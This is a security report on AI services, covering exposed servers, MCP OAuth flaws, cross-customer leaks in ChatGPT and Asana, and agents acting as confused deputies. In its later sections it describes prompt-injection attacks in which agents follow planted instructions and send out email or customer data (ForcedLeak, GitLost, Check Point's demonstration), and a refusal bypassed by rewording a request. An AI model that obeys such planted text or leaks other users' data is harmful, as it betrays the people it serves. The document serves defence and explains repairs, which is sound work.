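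The count of 35,000 Grok Build apps is a poor measure of how many builders made a mistake, since a calculator, a game or a restaurant menu should open without sign-in. The 3,784 medical exams and the Navy contractor's data in IBTimes UK's headline are much better evidence of harm, because nobody would publish those on purpose.

Mysterium VPN's 2% figure implies that at most 98% were left open. An HTTP authentication gate makes the web server refuse a request that arrives without credentials. Many products instead show every visitor an ordinary login page, which the server delivers successfully. A test that looks only for the gate would count these products as unprotected.

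Censys's total has a similar problem, since a reachable server may still require a password. Censys notes that exposure alone does not prove a system is vulnerable. The total rose 63% in the nine months to July 2026, as *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) also reports. Careless setup or the software's growing popularity might explain the rise.

The most common product in Censys's scan was n8n, which connects AI models to services such as Slack and Google Drive and stores the credentials for them. An attacker who breaks into an n8n server may therefore get into every service it connects to. Censys found 113,926 of these servers and could read the software version on 89% of them. Of those, 76% ran a release with at least one critical flaw. That is about 77,000 servers, or two-thirds of the total, slightly less than the "three in four" in Hinton's headline. Running an old version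 is a different problem from lacking a login, though each makes the other worse.

Only about 220 of the 1,100 endpoints in the Ollama scan had a model that a stranger could use, although the rest still accepted uploads of untrusted models. LeakIX later counted 12,269 open Ollama servers, with the most in the United States, China and France. Differences in scanning probably explain part of the tenfold gap between the two counts.

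Some apparently open servers are decoys that security researchers set up to record attacks, and a good decoy answers a scanner exactly as a real server would. A scanner can get better evidence by checking what a service does. Intruder, a security company, sent the word "Hello" to open Ollama servers that listed a model, to see which would reply. It also found more than 90 exposed systems for building chatbots, in sectors including government and finance. A stranger could have rewritten the chatbots' workflows or exposed their users' data.

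Many of these figures come from companies that sell protection against the problem they describe. These companies have a reason to prefer large totals and words like "exposed", but that does not make their counts wrong. Readers can usually correct for this by checking whether the company confirmed that a server was reachable, that it lacked a login, or that it gave out private data.

### A closer look at MCP servers

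The most carefully described scan covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which AI applications connect to outside tools and data. A remote MCP server might let AI agents call functions such as "search customers" or "edit document" over the internet. If the server does not check who is connecting, anyone can call those functions directly, without having to trick a model.

For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched FOFA and Shodan for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection, and only 7,973 replied correctly. The search engine count was therefore more than three times the number confirmed. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one that was not an MCP server.

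Of the 7,973, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 (29%) used a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, the system behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons.

Zhou and colleagues then looked at a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, where anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. It was assigned CVE-2025-61510. The researchers do not say how many servers they looked at, so the share of the 3,233 that held real data is unknown, though it may well be small.

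*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 audited MCP servers, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. These servers were not necessarily open, because a server without OAuth may still require a token or key. But the fixed tokens that the study documented were often predictable or empty, so they offered no more protection than having no token. In a larger pool of 640 servers, the study found 687 tools that required no credentials and had names or descriptions indicating that they run operating-system commands. If such a tool works as described, a stranger can use it to take control of the machine.

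### OAuth on MCP servers

OAuth lets a user give a program access to an account without giving it the password. On an MCP server it works roughly as follows:

1. The AI application registers with the server and gives a return address.
2. The application opens the server's approval page in the user's browser, where she logs in and agrees.
3. The server sends a one-time code to the return address.
4. The application exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to later requests.

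Whoever receives the code in step 3 can usually get the token and act as the user. On older systems, a developer normally registers an application by hand before anyone can use it. Many MCP servers instead use dynamic client registration, which automatically accepts registrations from anyone, because so many different applications connect to them.

An attacker can exploit this by registering an application with a return address on a site they control, then sending the victim a link to the real server's approval page. If the victim approves, the server sends the code to the attacker. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this flaw in a server that gives AI coding tools access to an application's error reports, and it was assigned CVE-2026-26390.

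They tested 119 servers in all and found at least one flaw in every one. The counts for the individual flaws were:

| Flaw | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Accepts any return address at registration | 114 |
| Lets an application skip or weaken PKCE, a protection for the one-time code | 81 |
| Approval page does not show the return address | 72 |
| Accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
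| Accepts an application ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Requires PKCE itself but omits it when connecting to another service | 12 |
| Lets an attacker alter a return address carried through another service's login | 7 |
| Accepts the same code twice | 6 |
| Lacks an unpredictable value that protects against forged requests | 3 |

These counts add up to 335, although Zhou and colleagues give a total of 325.

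In PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), the application generates a random secret, sends a scrambled version of it in step 2 and reveals the original in step 4. Someone who intercepts the code cannot use it without the secret. Zhou and colleagues write that enforcing PKCE would remove the most common flaw they found, but unrestricted registration is more common in their data. PKCE does not prevent the registration attack, because the attacker starts that request and so already knows the secret.

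The 114 servers with unrestricted registration may not all be faulty. Automatic registration exists so that unfamiliar applications can connect, and their return addresses will be unfamiliar too. The remaining safeguard is the user, who can refuse to approve an application she does not recognise. She cannot easily do this when the approval page hides the address, as it did on 72 of the servers. Zhou and colleagues recommend limiting the addresses a server will accept and always showing the address to the user.

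The finding that every server had a flaw applies only to an unusual subset of 119 servers, about 5% of the 2,428 with OAuth. The researchers started with the 1,118 that offered automatic registration, then removed duplicates and servers they could not test. These included 316 behind strict company access controls, which may well be better protected than average. The researchers did not take over any real user's account. Several vendors acknowledged or confirmed the reports, and nine of the flaws received CVE records.

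### Who should have checked

A 2025 CVE record, CVE-2025-48757, describes inadequate row-level security in sites that Lovable had generated. According to the record, Lovable disputes it because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data.

A platform cannot always tell which data is private, because software can't easily distinguish a table of public events from a table of private messages. But people use Lovable largely because they cannot program or do not want to, and many of them have probably never heard of row-level security. The platform could refuse to publish a table that has no access rules until the customer answers a plain question, such as "Who should be able to read these messages?" Answering would take each customer a few seconds and would spare thousands of people from having to discover the same fault on their own.

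The case against Ollama is weaker. By default it accepts connections only from the local machine, and the owner of an exposed server has usually changed that setting. The fixes insecurestack lists are also familiar to anyone who runs servers: restricting Ollama to the local machine again, putting it on a private network, or placing a login in front of it. Still, Ollama could require a password whenever it accepts connections from other machines, which would protect people who change the setting without understanding the consequences.

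Google's default contributed to the Chat & Ask AI exposure, but Codeway, a professional developer with tens of millions of users, had good reason to test whether one user could read another's messages. 302.ai likewise controlled its own storage bucket, which its customers had no practical way to inspect.

The designers of a standard also set defaults. The first version of MCP, in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers because developers mostly used the protocol on their own machines. A March 2025 revision introduced OAuth, and a November 2025 revision favored a safer way to identify applications, in which each application publishes a document describing itself on its own website. Zhou and colleagues think many developers built only enough to make connections work while the rules were changing. They want the standard to require PKCE and restrictions on return addresses,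 which it only recommends.

Platforms that host their customers' apps can also act on all of them at once when something goes wrong. The Grok Build apps went offline after the exposure, according to IBTimes UK. A mass shutdown protects people whose records are exposed, but it takes down harmless apps too and cannot recover data that someone has already copied.

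## Leaks between customers who share the same system

The 302.ai bucket and the open databases let in people with no account. Data can also leak between accounts even when every user has logged in correctly and asked only for their own records. This usually happens because many customers share some part of the system behind the login.

Tenant isolation is the separation of customers who share the same servers, caches or databases. A tenant may be one person with a ChatGPT account or a company with thousands of employees. Providers put many customers on the same equipment because separate equipment for each one would be expensive and would sit idle most of the time. Customers therefore depend on the provider's software to keep their data apart.

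Suppose the university chatbot stores recent answers temporarily in a cache to avoid paying for a model call each time someone repeats a question. The developer files each answer under the text of the question. Ana asks "When is my tuition payment due?" The chatbot checks her rights, looks up her record and answers "3 October". A minute later Ben logs in and types the same question. The server finds Ana's answer in the cache and sends it to him. Authentication worked for both students, but Ben's request never reached the code that checks whose record to read.

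The repair is to include the student in the label:

```
label = question                      # one answer for everybody
label = user.id + ":" + question      # one answer per student
```

This saves less money, because the chatbot no longer reuses one student's answer for another. The developer can still keep a shared cache of answers to questions like "When does the library open?", provided the chatbot produced those answers without reading anyone's records or earlier messages.

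### The parts that customers share

Caches are one of several shared parts in a typical AI service.

| Shared part | What it does | How data can cross |
|---|---|---|
| Cache | Keeps recent results for reuse | The label on a result omits its owner |
| Connection pool | Keeps links to a database or cache open, for requests to use in turn | A reply to one request stays on the link and reaches the next user |
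| Code-execution containers | Run the code a model writes, in a closed-off space for each session | Files remain from an earlier session, or several containers can reach the same service |
| Internal package store | Supplies those containers with software libraries | Containers can write to the store as well as read from it |
| AI gateway | Forwards many teams' requests to model companies, using keys it stores | One team's login can read another team's logs or use its keys |

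The tenants of a gateway are often teams within one company. The company stores its model providers' API keys in the gateway and gives each team a separate credential with a spending limit. The gateway handles every prompt, so an administrator role that is too broad could let the sales team read what the personnel department asks about employees. If several teams use the same provider key, the company can tell which team sent a request only from the gateway's log, not from the provider's records.

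### ChatGPT in March 2023

A connection pool caused the best-documented leak of this kind. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of another active user's conversations. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in another user's history. OpenAI took the service offline and later published a technical explanation, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*.

ChatGPT's servers kept user information in Redis, a fast data store, so that they did not have to query the main database for every request. They connected to it through an open-source library called redis-py, which keeps a pool of connections and reuses them. Each connection works like a pair of queues, with requests going in and replies coming out in the same order. The order is what matches a reply to its request, and a cancelled request could upset it:

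1. The server sends a request for Ana's account details over one of the connections.
2. Ana closes the page, and the server cancels the request before collecting the reply.
3. The library returns the connection to the pool with Ana's reply still to come.
4. The server uses the same connection to request Ben's account details.
5. The first reply in the queue is Ana's, so the server shows her details to Ben.

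Ben's own reply then goes to whoever uses the connection next, so one cancellation could affect several people until the connection closes.

Usually the mix-up only caused an error, because the leftover data was not the type the server expected. When the types matched, the server accepted the data as valid. The fault became much more frequent at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when a change to OpenAI's server caused a spike in cancelled requests.

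Checking Ben's permissions before the lookup would not have helped, because he had asked for his own record. The server has to check the reply as well. OpenAI added redundant checks that data from the cache matches the user who requested it. Such a check might look like this:

```
details = cache.get("account:" + user.id)
if details.owner_id != user.id:
    close_connection()
    details = database.get_account(user.id)
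```

Checking that a cached record belongs to the user requesting it works only if the record contains its owner's ID and the server has identified the user correctly. If the server also looks up session tokens in the cache, a reply matched to the wrong request could cause it to identify one customer as another, and every later check would then compare records against the wrong person. A developer can avoid this by putting the user's ID inside a digitally signed token, which the server can verify without the cache.

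The same bug may have exposed the payment information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. that day. The information included names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI did not say how many people the 1.2% represents, or how many users had their chat titles exposed, which could have included users who had never paid.

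The 1.2% includes everyone whose details may have been visible. Fewer people probably had their details seen, because another subscriber had to open a misdirected confirmation email or click "Manage my subscription" during those nine hours. OpenAI believed the number of people whose data had actually reached someone else was "extremely low".

OpenAI sent the Redis maintainers a patch, which they released. The company also strengthened its Redis servers to make connection errors less likely under heavy load. It restored ChatGPT and then the chat histories, except for a few hours of chats.

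### Asana's MCP server

Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could query their Asana data from AI applications. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could show one organisation's data to another organisation's users. According to UpGuard (2025), a security company that quotes Asana's notice to customers, the bug appears to have been there since the release, about five weeks earlier.

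Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) says the exposed data could include task details, comments, uploaded files, and information about projects and teams. Asana said the exposure was limited to what the MCP user had permission to see, probably meaning the user whose data leaked. If so, an organisation where one junior employee had connected an AI application would have had less data at risk than one where a director had.

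Asana said the exposure did not result from a hack, and UpGuard reports no sign that anyone viewed another organisation's data. Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, according to Lyons in The Register, and the cause is still unclear. It could have been a badly labelled cache, a mix-up between sessions or a missing ownership check.

Asana took the MCP server down as soon as it found the bug and corrected the code. According to SANS's *NewsBites*, the shutdown lasted from 5 to 17 June. Asana could keep the feature off for twelve days because it was optional and the main product worked without it. OpenAI didn't have that option in 2023 because the fault was in ChatGPT itself. Asana also reset every connection to the MCP server, so customers had to reconnect by hand. Asana said this let each organisation decide when to start using the feature again.

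During the shutdown, customers had little reason to suspect a leak. Asana called the outage "maintenance" in its status log, as copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). The company told customers about the exposure on 16 June.

Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. UpGuard says the notice went to every customer with a user who had tried the MCP server. The estimate may therefore count all of those customers, in which case far fewer could have had data reach another organisation.

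The notice also asked customers to review what they had recently accessed through the MCP server and delete anything that was not theirs. This request is reasonable but hard to carry out. The data went to an AI application, which may have mixed it into a summary. An employee who asked "What is overdue this week?" and got a list of twelve tasks might not notice that one belonged to another company. If she did, she would also need to delete the conversation in the AI application, which Asana does not control.

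### The package store behind ChatGPT's code containers

ChatGPT can write and run code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs the code in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. OpenAI blocked direct internet access from these containers and stopped different accounts' containers from communicating with each other. The code still needed software libraries, so OpenAI let the containers download them from an internal store, which ran on JFrog Artifactory.

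In September 2026 Check Point Research published a finding by Alexey Bukhteyev that data could cross between accounts through this store. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) explains that, besides allowing downloads, the containers' credentials let a container attach information to a stored package and read what other containers had attached. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes the researchers calling the result a "shared clipboard".

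Isolating the containers from each other was of limited use because they could all write to the same place. A container needs only read access to install a library, so OpenAI could have prevented the problem by withholding write access. It could also have kept each account's additions separate.

In a demonstration, the researchers combined the flaw with a prompt injection to move email data from a Gmail account connected to one ChatGPT account into another ChatGPT account, even though the store itself contained no email. The harm depended on what the victim had connected. Divya mentions Google Drive, Microsoft Teams, GitHub, uploaded files and chat history as other possible sources of data.

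Blocking internet access could not prevent this, because the data never left OpenAI's network on its way to the other account. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) compares the finding with ShadowLeak, an attack that the security company Radware demonstrated in September 2025. ShadowLeak also took data from a connected Gmail account, but sent it to a server outside OpenAI.

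OpenAI confirmed to Check Point that it had decommissioned the store, and the channel had stopped working by the time Check Point finished its report. Engineers can test this kind of repair conclusively by writing data from one account's container and trying to read it from another's. The containers presumably still need a source of libraries, and the same test would work on whatever replaced the store.

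Closing the channel removed one way for a deceived model to pass data to another account, but it did not make the model harder to deceive. TechRadar reports that Check Point warned that other AI platforms may have a similar design.

Security Arsenal, a security company, wrote that nobody had reported real-world abuse of the flaw by the time the flaw was published. This is weak evidence that none occurred, since a victim would probably not have known. The news reports also don't mention OpenAI searching its records for earlier misuse. A search that found nothing would be stronger evidence, if the records were detailed enough to show an attack.

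### Why customers rarely notice

The person whose data leaks usually sees nothing unusual, because the data appears on someone else's screen. In 2023, a ChatGPT user might have noticed an unfamiliar title in their history but could not have known that their own titles were appearing elsewhere. In Check Point's demonstration, the victim received a normal answer to their question. According to Divya, the only visible clue was a label saying that ChatGPT had "Talked to Gmail", which appeared after it had read the mailbox.

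A company's security team would have seen little more. Security Arsenal points out that the traffic goes to OpenAI's own addresses, which most companies allow, and that the attack runs no program on the employee's computer. It recommends checking identity logs, such as Google's records of which applications can access an account. These can show that ChatGPT had permission to read the mailbox, but the employee granted it for ordinary work.

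Customers cannot easily test for these faults. A tester with a second account can normally find an IDOR, but the Redis bug depended on the timing of other people's requests. If such a bug misdirected one reply in 100,000, a customer who sent 1,000 test requests would have about a 1% chance of seeing a stranger's data. A service that answered ten million requests an hour would misdirect about 100 replies in that time.

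Customers can do more to limit the damage from a leak than to detect one. eSecurity Planet suggests disconnecting services that the assistant does not need and turning on ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app performs an action. This setting could let the user refuse an unexpected request to read their email. It would not have helped with the Redis bug or Asana's bug, because neither involved the model misusing a connected app.

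### Working out whose data crossed

An ordinary server log may not show that one customer has received another's data. If Ben asks for his own account details and receives Ana's, the log may record only that Ben made a successful request. An investigator would also need a record of whose details were returned.

```
09:14:02  user=ben  requested=account:ben  result=ok

09:14:02  user=ben  requested=account:ben  returned_owner=ana
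          delivered=yes  connection=17
```

The owner's ID must come from the returned data itself, because copying it from the request would repeat the mistake. The `delivered` field shows whether the data reached Ben's browser or the server discarded it after an error. The connection number helps an engineer find other users whose replies were out of order. The provider doesn't need to log the account details themselves, which would create another copy to protect.

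Without such a log, the provider has to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI says it combined several data sources to identify the affected users precisely. It also improved its logging to show when the fault was happening, which suggests its earlier logs did not show this directly. It could say only that some payment details might have been exposed before 20 March and that it had confirmed no cases.

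Asana offered customers the logs for their own MCP users, to help them determine whether data had leaked between organisations. These logs are useful if they show which organisation owned each returned item. A list of times and successful requests would show that an employee had used the feature, but not whose tasks she had received. If an organisation's own tasks were exposed, the request would be in another customer's log, which Asana can search but the organisation cannot see.

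To trace a leak through a shared package store, the provider would need to know which container wrote each item, which containers later read it, and which account each container belonged to. Containers are temporary, so the provider would need to keep these records after deleting them. A container that is only installing a library has little reason to write to the store, so even a list of writes would narrow the search. If a provider shuts down a faulty store without first copying its logs, it may stop the leak but lose the best evidence of who used it.

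## Agents that act with more authority than the person asking

Check Point's demonstration worked because the victim had connected a Gmail account, so ChatGPT could read the victim's email. An AI agent is a product in which the model chooses and calls tools, often over many steps, to complete a task. To be useful, it needs access to other systems, which developers often provide through a single account with broad permissions that serves every user. The agent can then do things for users that they aren't authorized to do themselves.

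Suppose an online shop has a support agent that looks up orders and issues refunds. The agent runs under a service account, an account that belongs to a program, with permission to refund any order. A customer named Ben asks it to refund order 7731, which belongs to Ana, as a gift card sent to his email address.

1. Ben's browser sends his message with his session token. The server verifies the token, so it has established that the message is from Ben.
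2. The server adds the message to the prompt and sends it to the model.
3. The model outputs a tool call: `issue_refund(order=7731, amount=80, gift_card_to="ben@example.com")`.
4. The agent's software finds a tool with that name, checks that the order and amount are numbers, and runs it.
5. The payment system receives the request with the service account's key. The key is valid for every order, so Ben gets $80.

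Ben's identity is lost between steps 1 and 3. The tool call includes a destination email address but nothing that establishes who made the request. The payment system deals only with the service account, and its log shows that the support agent refunded an order. Naming Ben in the prompt would only leave the decision to the model.

The agent is a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy on operating systems. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem with a set R, which contains every permitted pair of a party and a resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when

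(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R.

In the shop, R contains the pair (agent, order 7731) but not (Ben, order 7731). The software in step 4 should have checked for Ben's pair, but in effect it relied on the agent's.

Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that agents built inside customer databases and project trackers often run on employee credentials, outside the company's identity controls. If a finance manager builds such an agent and shares it with a team, the whole team may get the manager's access.

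### An ordinary request can be enough

In September 2026 the security company Noma Security described a form of this fault in which the attacker, unlike Ben, needs no account. It called this Workflow Identity Hijacking. Alger (2026) explains in *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss* that the attacker sends a harmless-looking request through a channel open to anyone, such as a support inbox, a web form or a shared document. The workflow then carries out the request with its own credentials.

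For example, a company might set up an email address where managers can ask for sales figures. A model reads each email, the workflow fetches the figures from the company's records, and the sender gets a reply. A stranger who finds the address can get the figures the same way. The model has not made a mistake, because it understood the question and the figures are correct. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust points out in Alger's article that a finance chief and an anonymous attacker could send identical sentences. A filter that looks for manipulative wording would not catch the attacker's request, because it contains none.

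Haber's colleague Bradley Smith attributes the fault to a design decision by teams to connect a workflow to a privileged credential because that is the fastest way to get it running. "Backdoor" is a misleading word for this, since nobody planted anything. Smith also says most large companies already have workflows like this. He gives no figures, and Alger reports no actual theft, so it is hard to tell how common the fault is.

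Smith suggests a review that takes about a week. The company lists its AI automations, finds the least trusted person who can send text to each one, and assesses the automation as if that person were hostile. For the sales address, the review would immediately show that anyone with an email account can send requests to the automation.

In another case, the application did receive an identity, but the requester could change it. Praetorian's *As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter* describes InternalAssistant, a chatbot that required users to log in. Each request also carried a sequential number, `account_id`, which apparently determined whose conversation history the model received. Praetorian's testers tried the numbers from 1 to 57, asking the chatbot each time to summarise "our previous conversations". They sent each request five times because a model's answers vary. The chatbot summarised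 the conversations of many other users, and some summaries included names.

The developers had installed a filter against prompt injection and had instructed the model to protect sensitive information. The chatbot refused direct requests for another user's chat history, but the testers got it by asking for an analysis with quotations. The fix is to take the account from the login session and ignore any account number in the request. A stricter filter would not have fixed the fault, because people have good reasons to ask for a summary of their own chats, and the testers' request differed from a legitimate one only in the account number.

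This was an IDOR like the one in McHire, except that the user received the record through a model. The browser supplied `account_id`, whereas the model supplies the order number in the shop, and the server should not trust either value.

### Choosing the tools and checking the calls

Many developers use ready-made libraries, called frameworks, to turn a model's output into tool calls. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined whether three of these frameworks check the calls by default: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service.

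The study distinguishes capability gating from per-call authorisation. Capability gating decides which tools an agent has. If the support agent has no tool for deleting customers, no message can make it delete one. Per-call authorisation decides whether a particular call, with its values, is allowed. Capability gating would not stop Ben, because issuing refunds is the agent's job. Checking the format of the arguments would not stop him either, because 7731 is a valid order number.

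Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of specific versions of three frameworks and traced the path from the model's output to the tool. By default, none of the frameworks had a check that compares the actual values in the call with a policy before the tool runs and refuses the call if anything goes wrong.

| Framework | Limits on the agent by default | Values the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
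| LangChain and LangGraph | The list of tools, usually with a format check | Go to the tool with no check against a policy |
| LlamaIndex | The list of tools | Go to the tool with no check against a policy |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A list of allowed actions and the permissions of the Stripe key | Go to Stripe, including the amount, customer and payment |

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain ran it against a simulated shop. A second demonstration in LlamaIndex had the same result. The study did not attack any live service or examine Stripe's own servers, which may make further checks.

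These findings are about defaults and do not show how many products are vulnerable. A developer can put the check inside the refund tool, which is close to what OWASP recommends, and any of these frameworks will run it. Mellafe Zuvic therefore presents the results as opportunities for hardening and does not claim any CVEs. But a developer who chooses the tools carefully may wrongly think that access control is finished.

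Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached a similar conclusion about a partly different set. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorisation rules in the MCP standard. They looked for eight protections and found that the three frameworks had none of them by default. The MCP standard includes some, such as short-lived tokens that work on only one server, but many MCP servers don't implement these protections. It is unclear exactly which protections the standard includes, because the paper's two tables disagree on three of the eight.

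Mellafe Zuvic also built a control, ScopeGate, which stands between the model and the tools. It contains no model, and it allows a call only if the call passes every one of these checks:

1. The policy lists the tool.
2. Restricted values, such as the payout account, are on an approved list.
3. Any amount of money is a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, the call comes with a key that prevents the same action from running twice.

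| Test of ScopeGate | Unauthorised calls | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared attempts to get past it | 48 | 48 |
| An AI attacker that received the reason for each refusal, over 40 rounds | 29 | 29 |
| A payment agent running on the model Latam-GPT | 10 | 10 |

Most of these results are unsurprising, because comparing an account number with a list gives the same answer however persuasive the attacker is. The prepared attempts were still useful for finding mistakes in the control's code. An early version of ScopeGate rejected any amount above the ceiling but let through NaN ("not a number"), a value computers use for undefined results. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so the check for amounts above the ceiling missed it. The corrected version requires the amount to be within the allowed range, and NaN fails that test.

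ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test of normal use, but this is a small sample. A control that wrongly blocked one legitimate call in ten would still pass this test about 35% of the time.

The shop would also have to adapt the published design. A list of approved payout accounts can be the same for every conversation, but the orders Ben may refund are different from Ana's, so the shop would have to load each customer's orders from its database when the conversation starts. Mellafe Zuvic warns that no part of the policy may come from a model, even indirectly. If a model compiled the approved accounts from incoming invoices, an attacker could get onto the list by sending an invoice.

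### What a planted instruction adds

In a prompt injection, the user may have every right to use the agent, and the harmful instruction comes from someone else. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent but leaves out the restriction that the task is read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment system can verify which agent is calling, but it cannot detect that an outsider's email caused the call.

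Researchers have shown the same pattern in commercial products. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports on the security company AppOmni's work on Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI platform. A malformed customer request reaches an agent with few permissions, which creates an internal task for one with more permissions. Levi's *GitLost* describes a related flaw that Noma found in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. Someone with no login could post a crafted issue, a kind of public comment, in an organisation's public code repository and obtain data from its private ones.

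If GitHub's agent had been able to read only the public repository, anyone posting the same comment could have obtained only public code. Excess authority like this can go unnoticed for months in an agent that works well, until someone finds a way to get the agent to read their text.

### Why a better-behaved model is not enough

Better models follow planted instructions less often. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which each attack presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, of the kind a company might choose for a busy support service, attempted the action 60% of the time on average, while the 15 flagship models averaged 19%. gpt-4o-mini attempted it every time and gemini-3.1-pro-preview never did. The test counted attempts in a sandbox rather than actual breaches, and all the attacks came from one author's collection.

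The wording of the attack also made a large difference. In a separate comparison, gemma-3-12b-it never followed the instruction when it was crudely worded, but followed it 57% of the time when it seemed to be part of the task. A developer who tested only the crude version would have missed this vulnerability.

A low attack success rate is useful, especially if attackers get few tries, but a support inbox accepts as many emails as an attacker sends. If each email independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 500 has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

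Sometimes the model also has no reason to refuse. Pixelworx's *AI Agents Don't Know Whose Data They're Looking At* describes a developer's test of three models in a simulated shop. The frontier model refused every request to cancel a stranger's order but completed every request to look one up. Cancelling someone's order looks harmful, while looking up an order is what the tool is for. A smaller open-weights model leaked other customers' orders less consistently. After the developer added an ownership check to the tools, no model leaked anything, and customers could still ask about their own orders.

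Pixelworx concludes that better training did not shrink the gap. Three models are too few to support this, and the frontier model's refusals to cancel orders suggest that training helped with some actions. The developer also publishes the software that performed the check. Still, one would expect the same lookup result from any model without reliable information about who is asking.

*SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect permissions, isolates this problem with paired scenarios. In its confused deputy pairs, the request, tool and target are identical, and only the caller's identity changes. The model should act in one case and refuse in the other, so it cannot get both right by judging the request alone. Software has to supply the caller's identity, and once it has a reliable identity, it can also check whether that caller has permission.

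### Checking whose order it is

The most direct repair for the shop is to pass Ben's identity to the refund tool and check his rights there:

```
function issue_refund(session, order_id, amount):
    order = orders.find(order_id)
    if order is missing or order.owner_id != session.user_id:
        return "order not found"
    if not (0 < amount <= order.paid - order.refunded):
        return "amount not allowed"
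    payments.refund(order.payment_id, amount)
```

The model supplies `order_id` and `amount`. The server supplies `session` from Ben's login, and the model cannot change it. The new version also removes the gift card option, so refunds go back to the card that paid and an attacker has one less argument to control.

Some tools don't even need the model to supply an order number. In the refund example in Fissible's *verdict*, the package by the developer of the shop test, the application determines which order to refund without using the model's arguments. Searches need a different approach because the model has to choose what to look for. Fissible's *verdict-storefront*, a demonstration shop, first limits the search to the orders of the logged-in customer, Alice, and then applies the model's search terms. In one recorded run, the model wrongly told Alice that one of her own orders belonged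 to Bruno, but it revealed nothing about Bruno's orders.

This repair requires someone to write a rule for each tool and keep it up to date. The rules also need exceptions, since the shop's employees must be able to refund customers' orders. Outside services often cannot enforce these rules. Stripe's restricted keys can limit the kinds of action an agent takes, but Stripe cannot identify which of the shop's customers is typing, so the shop has to make that check itself. A task that runs overnight has no logged-in user, so it needs a named owner and its own narrow permissions.

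Even when an agent passes on the user's identity, an attacker whose text reaches the agent can exploit that user's broad rights. Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* describes ForcedLeak, a flaw that Noma found in Salesforce's Agentforce in 2025. An attacker submits a sales enquiry containing hidden instructions. When an employee later asks the agent about the enquiry, the agent also follows the hidden instructions and sends customer data to a web domain that Salesforce still trusted, although its registration had expired and it cost only $5 to buy. The employee was entitled to see the data, so a check on the employee's rights would have passed. The system also needed to check whether the recipient was entitled to see it.

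### Credentials that cover one task

A standing key works for anyone who obtains it, for as long as it exists. A safer credential covers one task and expires within minutes. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program that issues such credentials and checks every tool call against them. When one agent passes work to another, the broker issues a new credential that works only for the receiving agent and can have fewer permissions than the old one but never more. In the invoice example, the finance agent would have received a credential only for reading invoices, so the payment would have failed.

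Simulations tested the broker in 2,000 cases, in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. An attacker who controlled a second agent could reach all 8,100 actions when the agents shared one broad credential, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. That average depends on how small the simulated tasks were. A real task such as "sort out my inbox" needs much more access, and an attacker who controlled that agent would get all of that access.

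Each check of the token and its limits took about 2.6 millionths of a second on a laptop, which is negligible beside the time a model takes to respond. Looking up the owner of order 7731 in a database would take longer, but customers probably wouldn't notice. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker for others to test.

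The main drawbacks come from depending on the broker, which the shop has to run reliably because no agent can work without it. Long tasks outlast short-lived tokens, so the broker must renew them, and each renewal needs a rule about whether the task should continue. The broker must also identify the calling agent correctly. In one of Dantuluri and Sundi's tests, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim agent's identity. *The Machine With Many Faces* (Garzi, 2026) shows that an attacker with full control of a machine can obtain the identities of other programs running on it.

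### Asking a person to confirm

The agent can also ask the user for confirmation before it acts. This helps against planted instructions because the user knows what she asked for. If Ana requested a summary of her invoices and is asked to approve a $4,000 payment to an unfamiliar account, she can refuse. The confirmation request must show the actual values in the tool call, because the planted text may also have influenced the model's description of it.

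Asking the requester to confirm an action offers no protection when the requester is the attacker. Ben would confirm that he wants $80, and the stranger who emailed for the sales figures would confirm that request too. The approval has to come from someone with rights over the order or the data, such as Ana or an employee of the shop.

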